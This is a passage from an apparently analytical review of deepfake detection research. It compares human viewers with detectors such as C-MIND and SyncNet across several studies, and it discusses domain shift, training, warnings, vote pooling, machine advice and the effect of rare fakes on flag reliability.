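The multiplication and subtraction are done number by number. If a is (2, 1) and v is (2, −1), the product is (4, −1) and the difference is (0, 2). The values for the sound and the mouth match in the first position and conflict in the second, and the joined list includes evidence of both.

The order of steps 4 and 5 had a large effect on detection. Zong and colleagues also built a version that pooled the sound and the mouth separately over the whole clip before combining them. It caught 82 to 83% of lip-sync deepfakes but only about 6% of audio splices, while versions that compared frame by frame caught more than 90% of splices. Both the picture and the speech in a splice are real recordings, so there is little to detect except the mismatch, and pooling before combining averages the mismatch out.

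This result is good evidence that C-MIND detects splices by their mismatch, but weaker evidence that it detects lip-sync deepfakes that way. Since a version that can't compare individual moments still catches four out of five of these deepfakes, the generated mouths must contain other traces of the program that made them. The full detector can use those traces too, so its success with deepfakes doesn't show that it detected mouth movements that didn't match the words.

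### Ten observers and one detector

Zong and colleagues tested C-MIND on 320 genuine clips and 1,280 fakes from SyncSpeech, the collection of splices and lip-sync deepfakes that their ten observers also judged. They then tested it on 627 deepfakes from a second lip-sync program, Video-Retalking, which had not produced any of C-MIND's training clips. The observers did not judge these deepfakes.

| Share of clips labelled fake | Observers | C-MIND | SyncNet |
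|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clips | 8.4% | 0.9% | 74.4% |
| Audio splices | 87.5% | 95.8% | 79.1% |
| Lip-sync deepfakes, familiar program | 36.1% | 94.2% | 79.7% |
| Lip-sync deepfakes, new program | not tested | 82.8% | 80.2% |

The observers' d' was about 2.5 for splices and 1.0 for deepfakes. C-MIND's d' was about 4.1 for splices, 3.9 for deepfakes from the familiar program and 3.3 for deepfakes from the new one. C-MIND's values are imprecise because they depend on only three false alarms.

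The observers labelled only 36% of the deepfakes "fake", but they did better than guessing, because they gave that answer about four times as often for deepfakes as for genuine clips. If they had been just as able to tell the two apart but had not favoured answering "real", they would have judged about 69% of each kind correctly.

The reported averages exaggerate the gap between people and software. Zong and colleagues report 67.8% for the observers and 95.8% for C-MIND, averaged over five kinds of clip, four of them fake. That weighting lowers the scores of people who are cautious about calling a clip fake. When genuine and fake clips count equally, the figures are about 77% and 97%.

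That is still a large gap, but it depends on only ten people. Their percentages all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 320, so the group probably made 320 judgments about each kind of clip. That many judgments reduces the effect of chance in individual answers, but two or three inattentive viewers could still have moved a rate by several points. Zong and colleagues offer the comparison as background and say it does not prove that the detector is better.

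SyncNet accepted only 25.6% of the genuine clips and labelled every kind of clip fake at nearly the same rate, which gives a d' of about 0.2. A badly chosen cut-off could explain the rejected genuine clips, but not why SyncNet failed to separate them from audio splices, where no time offset should align sound and picture.

This is more puzzling because SyncSpeech comes from LRS3, a collection of filmed talks, and SyncNet usually gives genuine LRS3 clips high confidence, according to the scores that Nayak and colleagues gathered. Short clips may be part of the problem. Some in SyncSpeech last barely half a second, and Nayak and colleagues found that SyncNet's scores vary more on short videos. But this copy of SyncNet may also not have been working well, so C-MIND's lead over it is weak evidence of progress.

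### Detectors on familiar ground

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Illusions*, compared more people with more detectors. They showed 110 people 40 clips from FakeAVCeleb, a collection in which the sound, the picture or both may be fake. Participants knew that half of the clips were genuine. They judged every clip twice and learned after each answer whether the clip was real.

Participants were right 65.6% of the time and answered "fake" 41% of the time. With equal numbers of genuine and fake clips, these figures imply a hit rate of about 57% and a false-alarm rate of about 25%. Those rates correspond to a d' of roughly 0.8 and a moderate bias towards answering "real", even though participants had been told that half the clips were fake.

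The five detectors judged the same clips. Three of them got 39 out of 40 right, and the other two got 37 and 35. Forty clips are too few to rank the detectors, but even the weakest was clearly more accurate than the average person.

One of the detectors, LipForensics, uses only the picture and got 37 right. Four of the fakes had forged sound over a genuine picture, which a program cannot detect without access to the sound. Since LipForensics made only three errors, it must have labelled at least one of these four as fake for some other reason. Its score also shows that a detector could do very well on this test without comparing sound and picture.

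All five detectors had trained on FakeAVCeleb clips that were not in the test, which is normal practice. But the same programs had made the fakes in the training and test sets, so the training set contained many examples of exactly the flaws the detectors needed to find. C-MIND got 278 of 280 FakeAVCeleb clips right after training on more than 16,000 others.

A detector may also learn quirks of how researchers assembled a collection of clips. Zong and colleagues cite work in which audio-visual detectors exploited a silence at the start of clips. Such a clue raises a detector's score on the test but doesn't help it elsewhere. Participants in the study by Hashmi and colleagues also had some practice, but only on the 40 clips they were shown.

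### A judge chopping wood

In early 2025, an American judge asked researchers at Northwestern University to fake a video of him chopping wood. He sent them a real video, and they replaced his face with those of two volunteers. The detectors they tried could not classify the fakes correctly. The camera had moved and zoomed, the face was fairly small, and it was only partly visible in some frames, such as when he swung the axe down.

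In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested their suspicion that detectors do badly on ordinary home footage in general. They used two sets of 1,000 videos, and half the videos in each set were fake. The first set came from DF40, a standard collection of YouTube footage in which people mostly face the camera. For the second, CharadesDF, they had 100 people film themselves at home doing things like drinking from a mug or walking around while talking. They then swapped the faces with FaceFusion, a publicly available program that requires no coding.

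For each set, 100 people each judged 60 videos of about 30 seconds. The researchers also trained 32 detector designs on each of three collections, including DF40's training set. One of the 96 combinations did not work, which left 95 detectors.

| Accuracy | DF40 | CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Best detector | 93.4% | 63.1% |

Postiglione and colleagues conclude that people outperform detectors. On home videos, the average person outperformed even the best detector they tested by 15 percentage points. On DF40, people outperformed the average detector but not the best one.

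The DF40 average combines very different detectors. By their listed accuracies, 16 of the 95 beat the average person on DF40, and 15 of those 16 had trained on DF40. The average also includes detectors that had learned nothing useful. MesoNet, for example, labelled every DF40 clip fake after training on one collection and none fake after training on another. Nobody would choose such a detector for real work, so including it in the average understates how well software can do.

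Picking the best detector afterwards is also unrealistic, because a reviewer has to choose one before knowing the answers. The detector that scored highest on DF40, at 93.4%, classified only 52.0% of the home videos correctly. The 15 DF40-trained detectors that had beaten the average person all fell to between 50% and 63%. A good score on a standard collection therefore did not reliably predict which detector would work on new footage.

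People's scores on DF40 also varied, from between 30% and 68% in the lowest quarter of participants to between 81% and 98% in the top quarter. Each participant saw 60 clips, so luck accounts for some of the spread, but the best viewer scored higher than the best detector. Comparing the best detector with the average person would therefore be lopsided.

People did slightly better on the shakier home videos, by four points, possibly because the fakes in them were easier to spot. Face-swapping software has to follow a head that turns away or goes behind a mug and comes back, and it probably makes visible mistakes when it loses track. Different people judged the two sets, so the difference could also have other causes.

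The 95 detectors scored video frames and did not use the sound, so none of these results show how well software compares a voice with mouth movements. A face swap keeps the original speech and its timing, so even a detector that used both sound and picture might have found little mismatch between them.

### Still faces and moving ones

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that whether people or detectors did better depended on whether they were judging portraits or videos. In the first study, 2,203 students each rated 200 portraits, half of them generated by the program StyleGAN2. In the second, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second videos from the DeepFake Detection Challenge, with or without sound. The researchers tested two detectors on the portraits and two others on the videos.

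| | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits: people | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Portraits: better detector | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Videos: people | 50% | 25% | 63% |
| Videos: better detector | 83% | 86% | 49% |

The students could not tell generated portraits from photographs, and called both fake about a third of the time. They had a modest but real ability to tell fake videos from genuine ones, with a d' of about 0.7. The better video detector labelled nearly everything fake, and did so slightly more often when the video was genuine, so its 83% hit rate is misleading on its own. The second video detector was right only 39% of the time.

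Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that people benefit from the motion in a video and detectors are less able to use it. The first claim is plausible, since a face that looks perfect in a photograph may move oddly. But the portraits and videos were also forged in different ways, so the students may have done better on the videos partly because those fakes were worse.

The second half is less well supported. The researchers used different detectors for the portraits and the videos, and they kept the video test independent by choosing detectors that had not trained on clips from the DeepFake Detection Challenge. They acknowledge that this may have kept the software from performing at its best. The failure on video may therefore have more to do with unfamiliar clips than with motion.

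They also checked lip movements to find and exclude every fake with replaced sound. This was sensible for a study of faces, but it removed the kind of forgery for which comparing sound and picture would be most useful.

### Small edits to the picture

*FakeParts* (Brison, Daiboo and colleagues, 2025) compared videos in which only part of the picture is fake with videos generated entirely by programs such as Sora or Veo 2. The partial edits include face swaps, objects removed from a scene, extended edges and invented frames between real ones. Eighty people labelled 20 clips each, and the researchers ran seven detectors on the collection.

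People labelled 76.6% of the fully generated videos, 70.0% of the partial fakes and 24.2% of the genuine clips as fake. The abstract reports a drop of over 30% for partial edits, which is much larger than these results show. The type of edit mattered more than whether it was partial. People caught 98% of videos in which an animal's color had changed, 61% of face swaps and 59% of removed objects.

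Brison and colleagues report that people outperformed all seven detectors. Their figures can't establish this, because they compare the share of clips that people labelled fake with the average score that detectors gave, where 1 means certainly fake. A detector that scored every fake 0.3 and every genuine clip 0.01 would separate the two perfectly with a suitable cut-off, yet its average of 0.3 for fakes would look far worse than the people's 73%.

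This matters for at least one detector, C2P-CLIP, which gave fakes an average score of 0.289 and genuine clips 0.004. It gave face swaps the maximum score of 1.000, but fully generated videos averaged only 0.160. It was probably excellent at recognising one kind of fake and poor at several others. Another detector, CNNDetection, scored both fakes and genuine clips close to zero. It had been trained to detect images from an older type of generator, and had been 99.7% accurate on those.

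### Why the winner changes

The video studies conflict largely because detector accuracy ranges from below chance to nearly perfect, while human accuracy stays within a fairly narrow range.

| Test | People | Detectors | Trained on the same collection? | Forged speech or lips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | 67.8% | 95.8% | yes | in every fake |
| Hashmi and colleagues | 65.6% | 87.5–97.5% | yes | in most fakes |
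| Postiglione and colleagues, DF40 | 74.3% | 61.0% on average | about a third of them | in some fakes |
| Postiglione and colleagues, CharadesDF | 78.4% | 53.7% on average | no | no |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, videos | 63% | 49% and 39% | no | no |

Detectors outperformed people when all of the detectors had trained on fakes from the same collection as the test, but people did better when none had. A difference between training material and new material is usually called domain shift. It can come from a new forgery program or from a change in the recordings, such as a different camera, worse lighting or stronger compression.

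The study by Postiglione and colleagues shows the effect most clearly because they trained the same detector designs on different collections. On DF40, detectors trained on DF40 averaged 71%, while those trained on the other two collections averaged 57% and 55%. On the home videos, all three groups averaged 53% or 54%.

C-MIND performed better with a change of forgery program, detecting 82.8% of the Video-Retalking fakes. This was a mild test, though, because the fakes used footage from the same collection as the training clips, so only the program was new. Zong and colleagues did not test compression, lower resolution or background noise, all of which are common in clips that people forward.

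A detector's scores can also shift between kinds of genuine footage. Nayak and colleagues reported that SyncNet's average confidence was 7.6 for real speech in LRS3, a dataset of filmed talks, but only 3.6 for scenes from the television series *Heroes* in the original English and 1.9 for the German dub. A cut-off of 5, tuned on the filmed talks, would reject the typical original scene along with the dubbed one.

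Some developers try to avoid the problem by training detectors only on genuine videos. The detectors learn which sounds and mouth movements normally occur together, and flag clips in which the combination is unlikely. They can't come to rely on the flaws of one forgery program, but their accuracy still depends on how similar the training videos are to the ones being checked, as the *Heroes* scores show.

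Audio-visual clues could also explain the outcomes. In the two tests that detectors won outright, most fakes had forged speech or lips, and software may be better than people at comparing sound with picture. These were also the two tests with familiar fakes, so the results can't separate the two explanations. LipForensics did well without any sound, which suggests that familiarity mattered more, at least with FakeAVCeleb.

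To separate them, researchers would need to give people and an audio-visual detector the same lip-sync deepfakes, made with a program and footage new to the detector. Zong and colleagues came close with Video-Retalking, but they didn't show their observers those clips. None of these comparisons used forgeries that had circulated online. Detectors could score much lower on such forgeries than their published accuracy, and results on the home videos suggest that they often will.

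### Different mistakes

People mistake fakes for genuine clips more often than the reverse. This was true of the observers in SyncSpeech, the participants in the study by Hashmi and colleagues, and the students in the study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues. Participants in the study by Brison and colleagues showed almost no bias, so the tendency isn't fixed, but none of these groups leaned clearly towards answering "fake".

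Postiglione and colleagues describe people and detectors as making opposite mistakes. People as a group were confidently wrong about 27 clips, 22 of which were fakes they accepted as genuine. Detectors as a group were confidently wrong about eight clips, all genuine ones they rejected as fake. No clip misled both groups. This suggests that people and software could correct each other, although eight clips are not much evidence about detectors.

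A detector can fail by labelling too many videos fake or too few. Based on rates calculated from published scores, the best detector on DF40 labelled about 77% of the fake home videos fake, but also about 72% of the genuine ones. MesoInception, another detector trained on DF40, labelled only about 12% of the fakes and 11% of the genuine videos fake. Neither could usefully distinguish fake from genuine videos in this footage, but a reviewer who relied on the first would reject most genuine evidence, while one who relied on MesoInception would accept most forgeries.

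Moving the cut-off would not have fixed the detectors' performance on the home videos, because their scores barely separated fakes from genuine clips. AUC is the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random genuine clip, so it doesn't depend on any cut-off, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The detector that did best on DF40 had an AUC of 0.98 there and 0.56 on the home videos.

People and detectors also get different clips wrong. On DF40, human accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest, and detector accuracy rose too, but by less. Image noise and color balance affected detectors but made little or no difference to people. Detectors, unlike people, did worse when the eyes were further apart in the picture. Together, these features explained at most 14% of the variation in accuracy, too little to predict reliably which clips a detector will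 get wrong.

Detectors' confidence was also a poor sign of whether they were right. Postiglione and colleagues converted both human ratings and detector scores to a confidence between 50% and 100%. On the home videos, people averaged 90% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong, while detectors averaged 82% and 80%. A person's hesitation over a clip is therefore useful information, but a detector may give a score of 0.95 as readily on unfamiliar footage as on footage it can classify reliably.

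## Experiments on training, feedback, pooled votes and machine advice

People and detectors get different clips wrong, and people tend to be less confident when they are mistaken. Reviewers might therefore do better with practice, second opinions or advice from software. Researchers have tested each of these, mostly in experiments lasting an hour or less. A useful method has to raise d' (the ability to tell forged from genuine), because one that only lowers c (the threshold for calling a clip forged) catches more forgeries but also rejects more genuine recordings.

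### Feedback on the same clips

*Fooling the Mind Twice* tested whether people improve after learning the right answers. Its 110 participants judged 40 videos of people talking twice and saw the right answer after each judgment. They all did this first with clips from FakeAVCeleb and then with clips from the DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC).

| | FakeAVCeleb, first round | FakeAVCeleb, second round | DFDC, first round | DFDC, second round |
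|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.3% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| Fakes caught | 51.1% | 61.2% | 46.6% | 61.4% |
| Real clips called fake | 24.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 25.1% |
| d' | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| c | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The FakeAVCeleb half is evidently the same experiment that Hashmi and colleagues reported in 2024, so only the DFDC half adds new evidence. The two papers give the same averages for both rounds, the same test statistic of 5.61, and the same sample of 110 people, with an identical mix of sexes, native languages and computer skills.

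False alarms did not change significantly in either half, and the gain came from catching more fakes. The d' and c values, calculated from the average error rates, suggest that participants became better at separating the two kinds of clip and also less inclined to answer "real". But they had already seen the answers, and someone who remembers that the clip of a certain singer was fake will have a higher d' without having learned anything about deepfakes. The experiment did not include a test with unseen clips, which would have settled whether participants had learned to spot fakes or only remembered the answers.

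If memory explains the improvement, participants' memory was poor. They changed their answer in 27.6% of cases for FakeAVCeleb and 32.9% for DFDC, and many of those changes were for the worse. In the FakeAVCeleb half, they corrected 709 of their 1,615 first-round mistakes but changed 503 correct answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 206 correct answers out of 4,400.

Participants had received feedback on 80 answers before they first saw the DFDC clips, but what they learned may not have carried over. They started the new set with a d' of 0.51, and their tendency to answer "real" was back where it had been at the start of the experiment. This is weak evidence, because the DFDC clips may have been harder, but it doesn't suggest that feedback on one set of fakes prepares people for another.

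Feedback did not eliminate overconfidence either. Participants saw a running score throughout the FakeAVCeleb half, but their confidence still averaged 77.6%, compared with 65.6% accuracy. For DFDC the gap was slightly larger, and the more confident participants were not significantly more accurate.

### Training on generated faces

The most impressive gains from training are for still portraits. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) made use of the fact that generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. People can see these qualities but misinterpret them, and often mistake odd-looking real faces for fakes.

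In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues had 45 people at the Australian National University rate about 100 faces on these six qualities. They told participants which faces were generated, but left them to work out how the qualities differed. Participants took tests before and after the training, with faces that were not part of it. In one test, they had to pick the generated face from a group of one generated and two real faces. They succeeded 40% of the time before training and 80% afterwards.

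Guessing would have given 33%, so the participants started barely better than chance. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, their scores of 40% before training and 80% after it correspond to a d' of about 0.2 and 1.65. An unbiased judge who saw one face at a time would then be right about 55% of the time before training and 80% after it. This improvement is smaller than a doubling, but still far larger than the one from feedback on talking videos.

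Participants could not have improved by remembering the answers, because the test faces were new. A comparison with a separate group that took the tests twice without training showed that practice did not account for the gains either. A laboratory at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the experiment, and MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports an improvement there of nearly 30 per cent in under an hour.

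However, all the generated faces came from one program, StyleGAN3. In Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel calls it an open question whether the skill extends to other generators, and her team does not yet know how long it lasts. Training in a similar programme still worked in a surprise test 20 days later, according to University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). Trainees spent 15 to 20 minutes learning directly which impressions mislead them, which are useful and which to ignore. More than 600 people took part in the tests. The training raised hits and reduced false alarms, so it improved sensitivity and did not just make people suspicious. Software trained on the same cues did better than the trainees, with 94% accuracy.

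### Training on visible flaws

Older training programmes mostly teach people to look for mistakes in the picture, such as an extra tooth or a blurred hairline. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave a five-minute lesson of this kind, including ten practice faces with feedback, to ordinary people and to "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. They compared them with untrained people from the same two groups.

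| | Fakes caught | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

A negative d' means that people called real faces fake more often than they did generated ones. Training greatly raised ordinary people's hit rate, but it only brought their ability to tell real faces from generated ones from worse than guessing up to guessing. When Gray and colleagues showed a real face beside a generated one, so that a tendency to answer "fake" could not help, trained ordinary people picked the generated face 48% of the time and super-recognisers picked it 64% of the time. An employer who needs people to check portraits might therefore gain as much from choosing the right reviewers as from training them.

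*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reports that a lesson in spotting synthetic faces mainly made people more suspicious. The researchers randomly divided 184 people into two groups. Everyone judged 16 faces. One group then learned to inspect a face region by region for flaws while the other had a coffee break, and everyone judged 16 more faces.

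After training, participants caught 79% of the generated faces, up from 57%, but they also called 37% of the real faces fake, up from 22%. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.94 to 1.15, while their response bias (c) moved from 0.30 to −0.24, a shift from favouring "real" to favouring "fake". The group that took a coffee break instead hardly changed. Final accuracy was 71% for the trained group and 68% for the coffee-break group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

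The change after the lesson depended on how the fake faces were made. Half came from StyleGAN2 and half from a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise. For the diffusion faces, hits rose from 89% to 95%, but d' stayed at about 2.0, so answering "fake" more often can explain the whole rise. For the StyleGAN2 faces, hits rose from 25% to 63%, and d' rose from about 0.1 to 0.7. This looks like real learning, but the result is based on only four StyleGAN2 faces before the lesson and four after.

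### From portraits to talking videos

Dawel and colleagues used qualities that distinguish real people's faces from generated faces of people who don't exist, which look too symmetrical and too forgettable. These qualities don't help people detect audio splices, lip-sync deepfakes or face swaps, because all three show a real person.

Dawel and colleagues suggest adapting their training method to other media but have no evidence yet that it would work. The same clues do not apply to talking videos, but trainees could rate the videos on how closely the lips fit the words, how well the voice suits the face and how natural the pauses are. They could then see which videos are fake and work out for themselves which ratings matter.

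Training may help people less with talking videos than with portraits. Practice at judging the timing of flashes and beeps does not reliably help people judge the timing of speech, so this learning can be quite specific. Portrait training also relies on a quality of the whole picture that people can already see but misinterpret. In a video with one altered word, the evidence lasts a fraction of a second, and a trainee who misses it has nothing to interpret. Training seems more promising for forgeries that affect every second of a clip. A convincing test would train people on talking videos made with some programs, then test them on videos of new speakers made with a program not used in training.

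### Warnings and lists of signs

Warnings are much easier to provide than training, and a website can attach one to every suspect video. In the experiment in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, unwarned participants watching in a natural setting were no more likely to notice anything unusual if they saw a deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise than if they saw only genuine videos. Other participants were told that at least one of five videos was a deepfake and asked to identify which. Only 21.6% selected the single fake and no genuine videos.

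Among people who chose just one video, 39.3% chose correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing among five, so the warning did help some people find the fake. But 78.4% of all participants accused at least one genuine video, either by choosing a single wrong one or by choosing more than one, as a little under half did. The wording, "at least one", probably encouraged people to choose several.

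Some warnings also explain what to look for. In the study by Hashmi and colleagues, half of the participants first read a note about inconsistent shadows, odd hair, lips that do not fit the words, brief glitches and facial expressions that do not suit the voice. The note made no significant difference to their accuracy. Fifty-five people in each half may have been too few to detect a small benefit, and the other half may have learned similar things from the feedback after every clip. But Soprano and colleagues cite two other studies with similarly modest results. In one, by Köbis and colleagues, accuracy stayed close to chance even with warnings or financial incentives. In the other, Somoray and Miller found that teaching detection strategies produced small improvements at best.

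The evidence conflicts on whether tips make people distrust genuine material. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that brief tips helped people tell real images from fake ones without making them more sceptical of the real ones. By contrast, it notes that people in an earlier study became more inclined to call images synthetic after repeatedly seeing tips about visual flaws. The paper suggests that the results may differ because the earlier study repeated its tips and the newer one focused on a few especially telling flaws.

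This is plausible, because each reminder to look for flaws implies that there are flaws to find. The lesson by Rehman and colleagues covered five regions of the face and five categories of flaw, including skin that is too smooth and skin that is too textured. With a list that long, a viewer can find something wrong with almost any photograph. For talking videos, a short tip such as "watch whether the lips close on p, b and m" would at least let viewers clear some genuine clips, but it would catch only some forgeries, since a good lip-sync program closes the lips at the right moment.

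### When a majority helps

Instead of improving each judge, a platform can ask several and take a vote. If every judge catches a given fake with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least k of n judges catch it is

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of n. With more judges, the result moves towards certainty in whichever direction the individual judge leans. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than one judge, and if it is below one half, a majority is more likely to be wrong.

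Soprano and colleagues collected ten judgments of each video and counted a tie as authentic, so the pooled verdict was "manipulated" only if at least six workers chose it. Individual workers caught 45.3% of the AV-Deepfake1M fakes. At that rate, the formula predicts that a pooled vote will catch a fake only about 27% of the time, and the pooled votes actually caught 10 of the 36 fakes (27.8%). Individual workers caught 63.3% of the fakes among the longer TMC videos, and at that rate the formula predicts that a pooled vote will do better than one worker, catching about 71%.

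The close match for AV-Deepfake1M does not prove that the formula's assumptions are correct, because different patterns can produce 10 out of 36. For example, some fakes may have been obvious to nearly everyone and others to nobody. Soprano and colleagues note that voting cannot catch manipulations that most workers consistently miss.

But the poor result comes partly from the rule that six workers must agree. Individual workers also called 22.5% of the genuine clips fake, and the same formula gives the results for both genuine and fake clips under other rules.

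| Workers needed to call a clip fake | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 90% | 40% |
| 4 of 10 | 74% | 17% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 5% |
| 6 of 10 | 27% | 1% |

A majority vote among ten workers misses most of these fakes but almost never flags a genuine clip. If four of the ten votes were enough to flag a clip, the group would catch far more fakes than one worker and wrongly flag fewer genuine clips. A majority vote therefore leaves some of the information in ten cautious workers' judgments unused. The table describes an ideal case in which all fakes are equally hard to spot, and any real benefit would be smaller. A platform would also have to set the threshold using clips it knows to be real or fake, and check it again whenever the forgeries or the workers change.

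Pooling worked much better in a study by Postiglione and colleagues. Each video in their two collections had about six human ratings. They turned the ratings into probabilities that the video was fake and averaged them, giving more weight to people who had been right more often on other videos.

| Accuracy | DF40 | CharadesDF (home videos) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| People pooled | 89.0% | 92.8% |
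| Detectors pooled | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors pooled | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Simple voting would produce about the same gains. If six independent judges were each right 74.3% of the time and a coin toss settled ties, their vote would be right 89% of the time. If each were right 78.4% of the time, it would be right 93% of the time. The elaborate weighting may therefore have mattered less than how accurate the individual viewers already were. In the study by Soprano and colleagues, most workers missed the typical short edit, and taking a majority vote made detection worse.

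Pooling also removed most of the confident mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues counted how often a judgment was off by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, such as giving a fake less than a 30% chance of being fake. The rate of such errors fell from 19% for single viewers to 2% for pooled viewers on DF40, and from 17% to 1% on the home videos. This reduction may matter more to a reviewer than the rise in average accuracy, since people rarely recheck a verdict that seems certain.

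Research on generated portraits has produced similar results. Gray and colleagues describe one study in which pooling improved detection and another in which it gave ordinary viewers no advantage. Their own untrained viewers called real faces fake more often than they called generated faces fake, and no threshold would produce good verdicts from such viewers.

### Adding software to the vote

The last row of the table shows the results when Postiglione and colleagues averaged the pooled human probability with the pooled detector probability, giving each equal weight. This raised accuracy on DF40 from 89.0% to 94.1%. On the home videos, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.4%, which is well within the margin of error.

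It is somewhat surprising that detectors with 60.7% accuracy did so little harm when they were given half the weight. When many unreliable detectors disagree, their average tends to fall near 0.5, which hardly affects the outcome if people are fairly sure. A single detector could do more damage, because individual detectors made confident errors 32% of the time on the home videos, compared with less than 1% for the pooled detectors.

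Combining people and detectors left no confident errors in either collection, which is a benefit even where accuracy did not rise. However, the method needs about six people and dozens of detectors for every video, along with a record of how accurate each has been. A detector's record could be misleading for unfamiliar footage.

### Advice from a detector

Postiglione and colleagues had people answer without seeing any detector's score, then combined the judgments by calculation. In practice, a reviewer is more likely to see the score first or to reconsider after seeing it. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The reviewer may follow a wrong verdict, or fail to look for a problem because the software has not flagged one.

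*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) tested machine advice in two online studies with 15,016 participants. People and the leading detector were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Participants who saw the detector's prediction were more accurate than either people or the detector alone. But when the prediction was wrong, it often made them less accurate than they had been without it.

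Whether advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it is right. Take an invented reviewer who is right 70% of the time alone, 85% of the time after correct advice and 45% after wrong advice. If the detector is right with probability a, the reviewer's accuracy is

accuracy = 0.85 × a + 0.45 × (1 − a)

With advice from a detector that is 90% accurate, the reviewer's accuracy rises to 81%. With a detector that is 54% accurate, about the average that Postiglione and colleagues found on home videos, it drops to about 67%. The advice helps this reviewer only if the detector is more than 62.5% accurate, and a detector that exceeds that on one kind of footage can fall below it on another.

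Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the software.

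For suspect videos, this would mean that a person who overrules an excellent detector usually makes the result worse, while a skilled viewer can benefit from a mediocre one. Gray and colleagues mention a similar problem in matching photographs of faces, where the best software now outperforms typical people and a human reviewer can introduce errors. This is harder to act on with deepfakes, because the same detector may be far better than the reviewer on one clip and no better than chance on the next. The meta-analysis also covers tasks such as medical diagnosis, so its average can't be used to estimate how large the loss would be for forged speech.

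Detectors could explain their verdicts. *Fooling the Mind Twice* recommends software that points out faulty faces, traces of artificial speech or mismatches between sound and picture, but does not test any. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, tested a version of this with portraits and more than 1,560 people. Some saw the software's verdict, some saw a map of the regions that had influenced it, and some saw both. The plain verdict helped more than the map.

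A map shows where the software found something, but the viewer still has to see what is wrong there, and a good forgery may have no visible flaw. For talking videos, marking a moment might be more useful than marking a region. Viewers in the study by Cai and colleagues could hardly ever locate a one-word edit, so software that directed them to the right half-second would solve the problem of locating it. But it could also direct them to a harmless half-second in a genuine recording, and a viewer who expects a fault may well believe there is one.

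## Evidence from real review work and the effect of rare fakes

Most participants in detection experiments know that some of the clips are fake, and they see many fakes. People who check recordings at work usually have neither advantage. A bank clerk on video calls may go months without encountering a forgery, and gets no warning when one comes. Clerks and editors also have little time, because the caller wants the money today or a rival outlet has already published the clip. But they can consider information that experimenters usually hide, such as who sent the recording and who would gain from it. Sarah Barrington, who researches media authentication at the University of California, Berkeley, told the journalist Bensen (2026) that people should step back from the content and ask who is posting it and why. She gives no figures for how well this works, but simple arithmetic shows why the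 source matters so much when fakes are rare.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose one reviewer checks all 100,000 clips that a platform receives, and 100 of them are fake. The first reviewer in the table does as well as the hearing participants in the study by Pasternak and colleagues. The second does as well as the ten observers who judged lip-sync deepfakes for Zong and colleagues.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
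|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 36% |
| False-alarm rate | 11% | 8.4% |
| Fakes flagged | 87 | 36 |
| Real clips flagged | 10,989 | 8,392 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fakes let through | 13 | 64 |
| Fakes among the accepted clips | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 1,400 |

The first reviewer is good at the job, but more than 99% of her flags are wrong because there are 999 real clips for every fake. If each flag takes ten minutes to follow up, checking them all takes about 1,850 hours, nearly a year's work for one person, and finds 87 fakes. When fakes are this rare, overall accuracy is not a useful measure of a reviewer's value. Hers is 89%, while someone who accepted every clip without watching would score 99.9%.

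The share of flags that are right follows from Bayes' rule:

P(fake | flagged) = H × p / [H × p + F × (1 − p)]

Here H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the prevalence.

| Prevalence | First reviewer's flags that are right | Second reviewer's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 81% |
| 10% | 47% | 32% |
| 1% | 7% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

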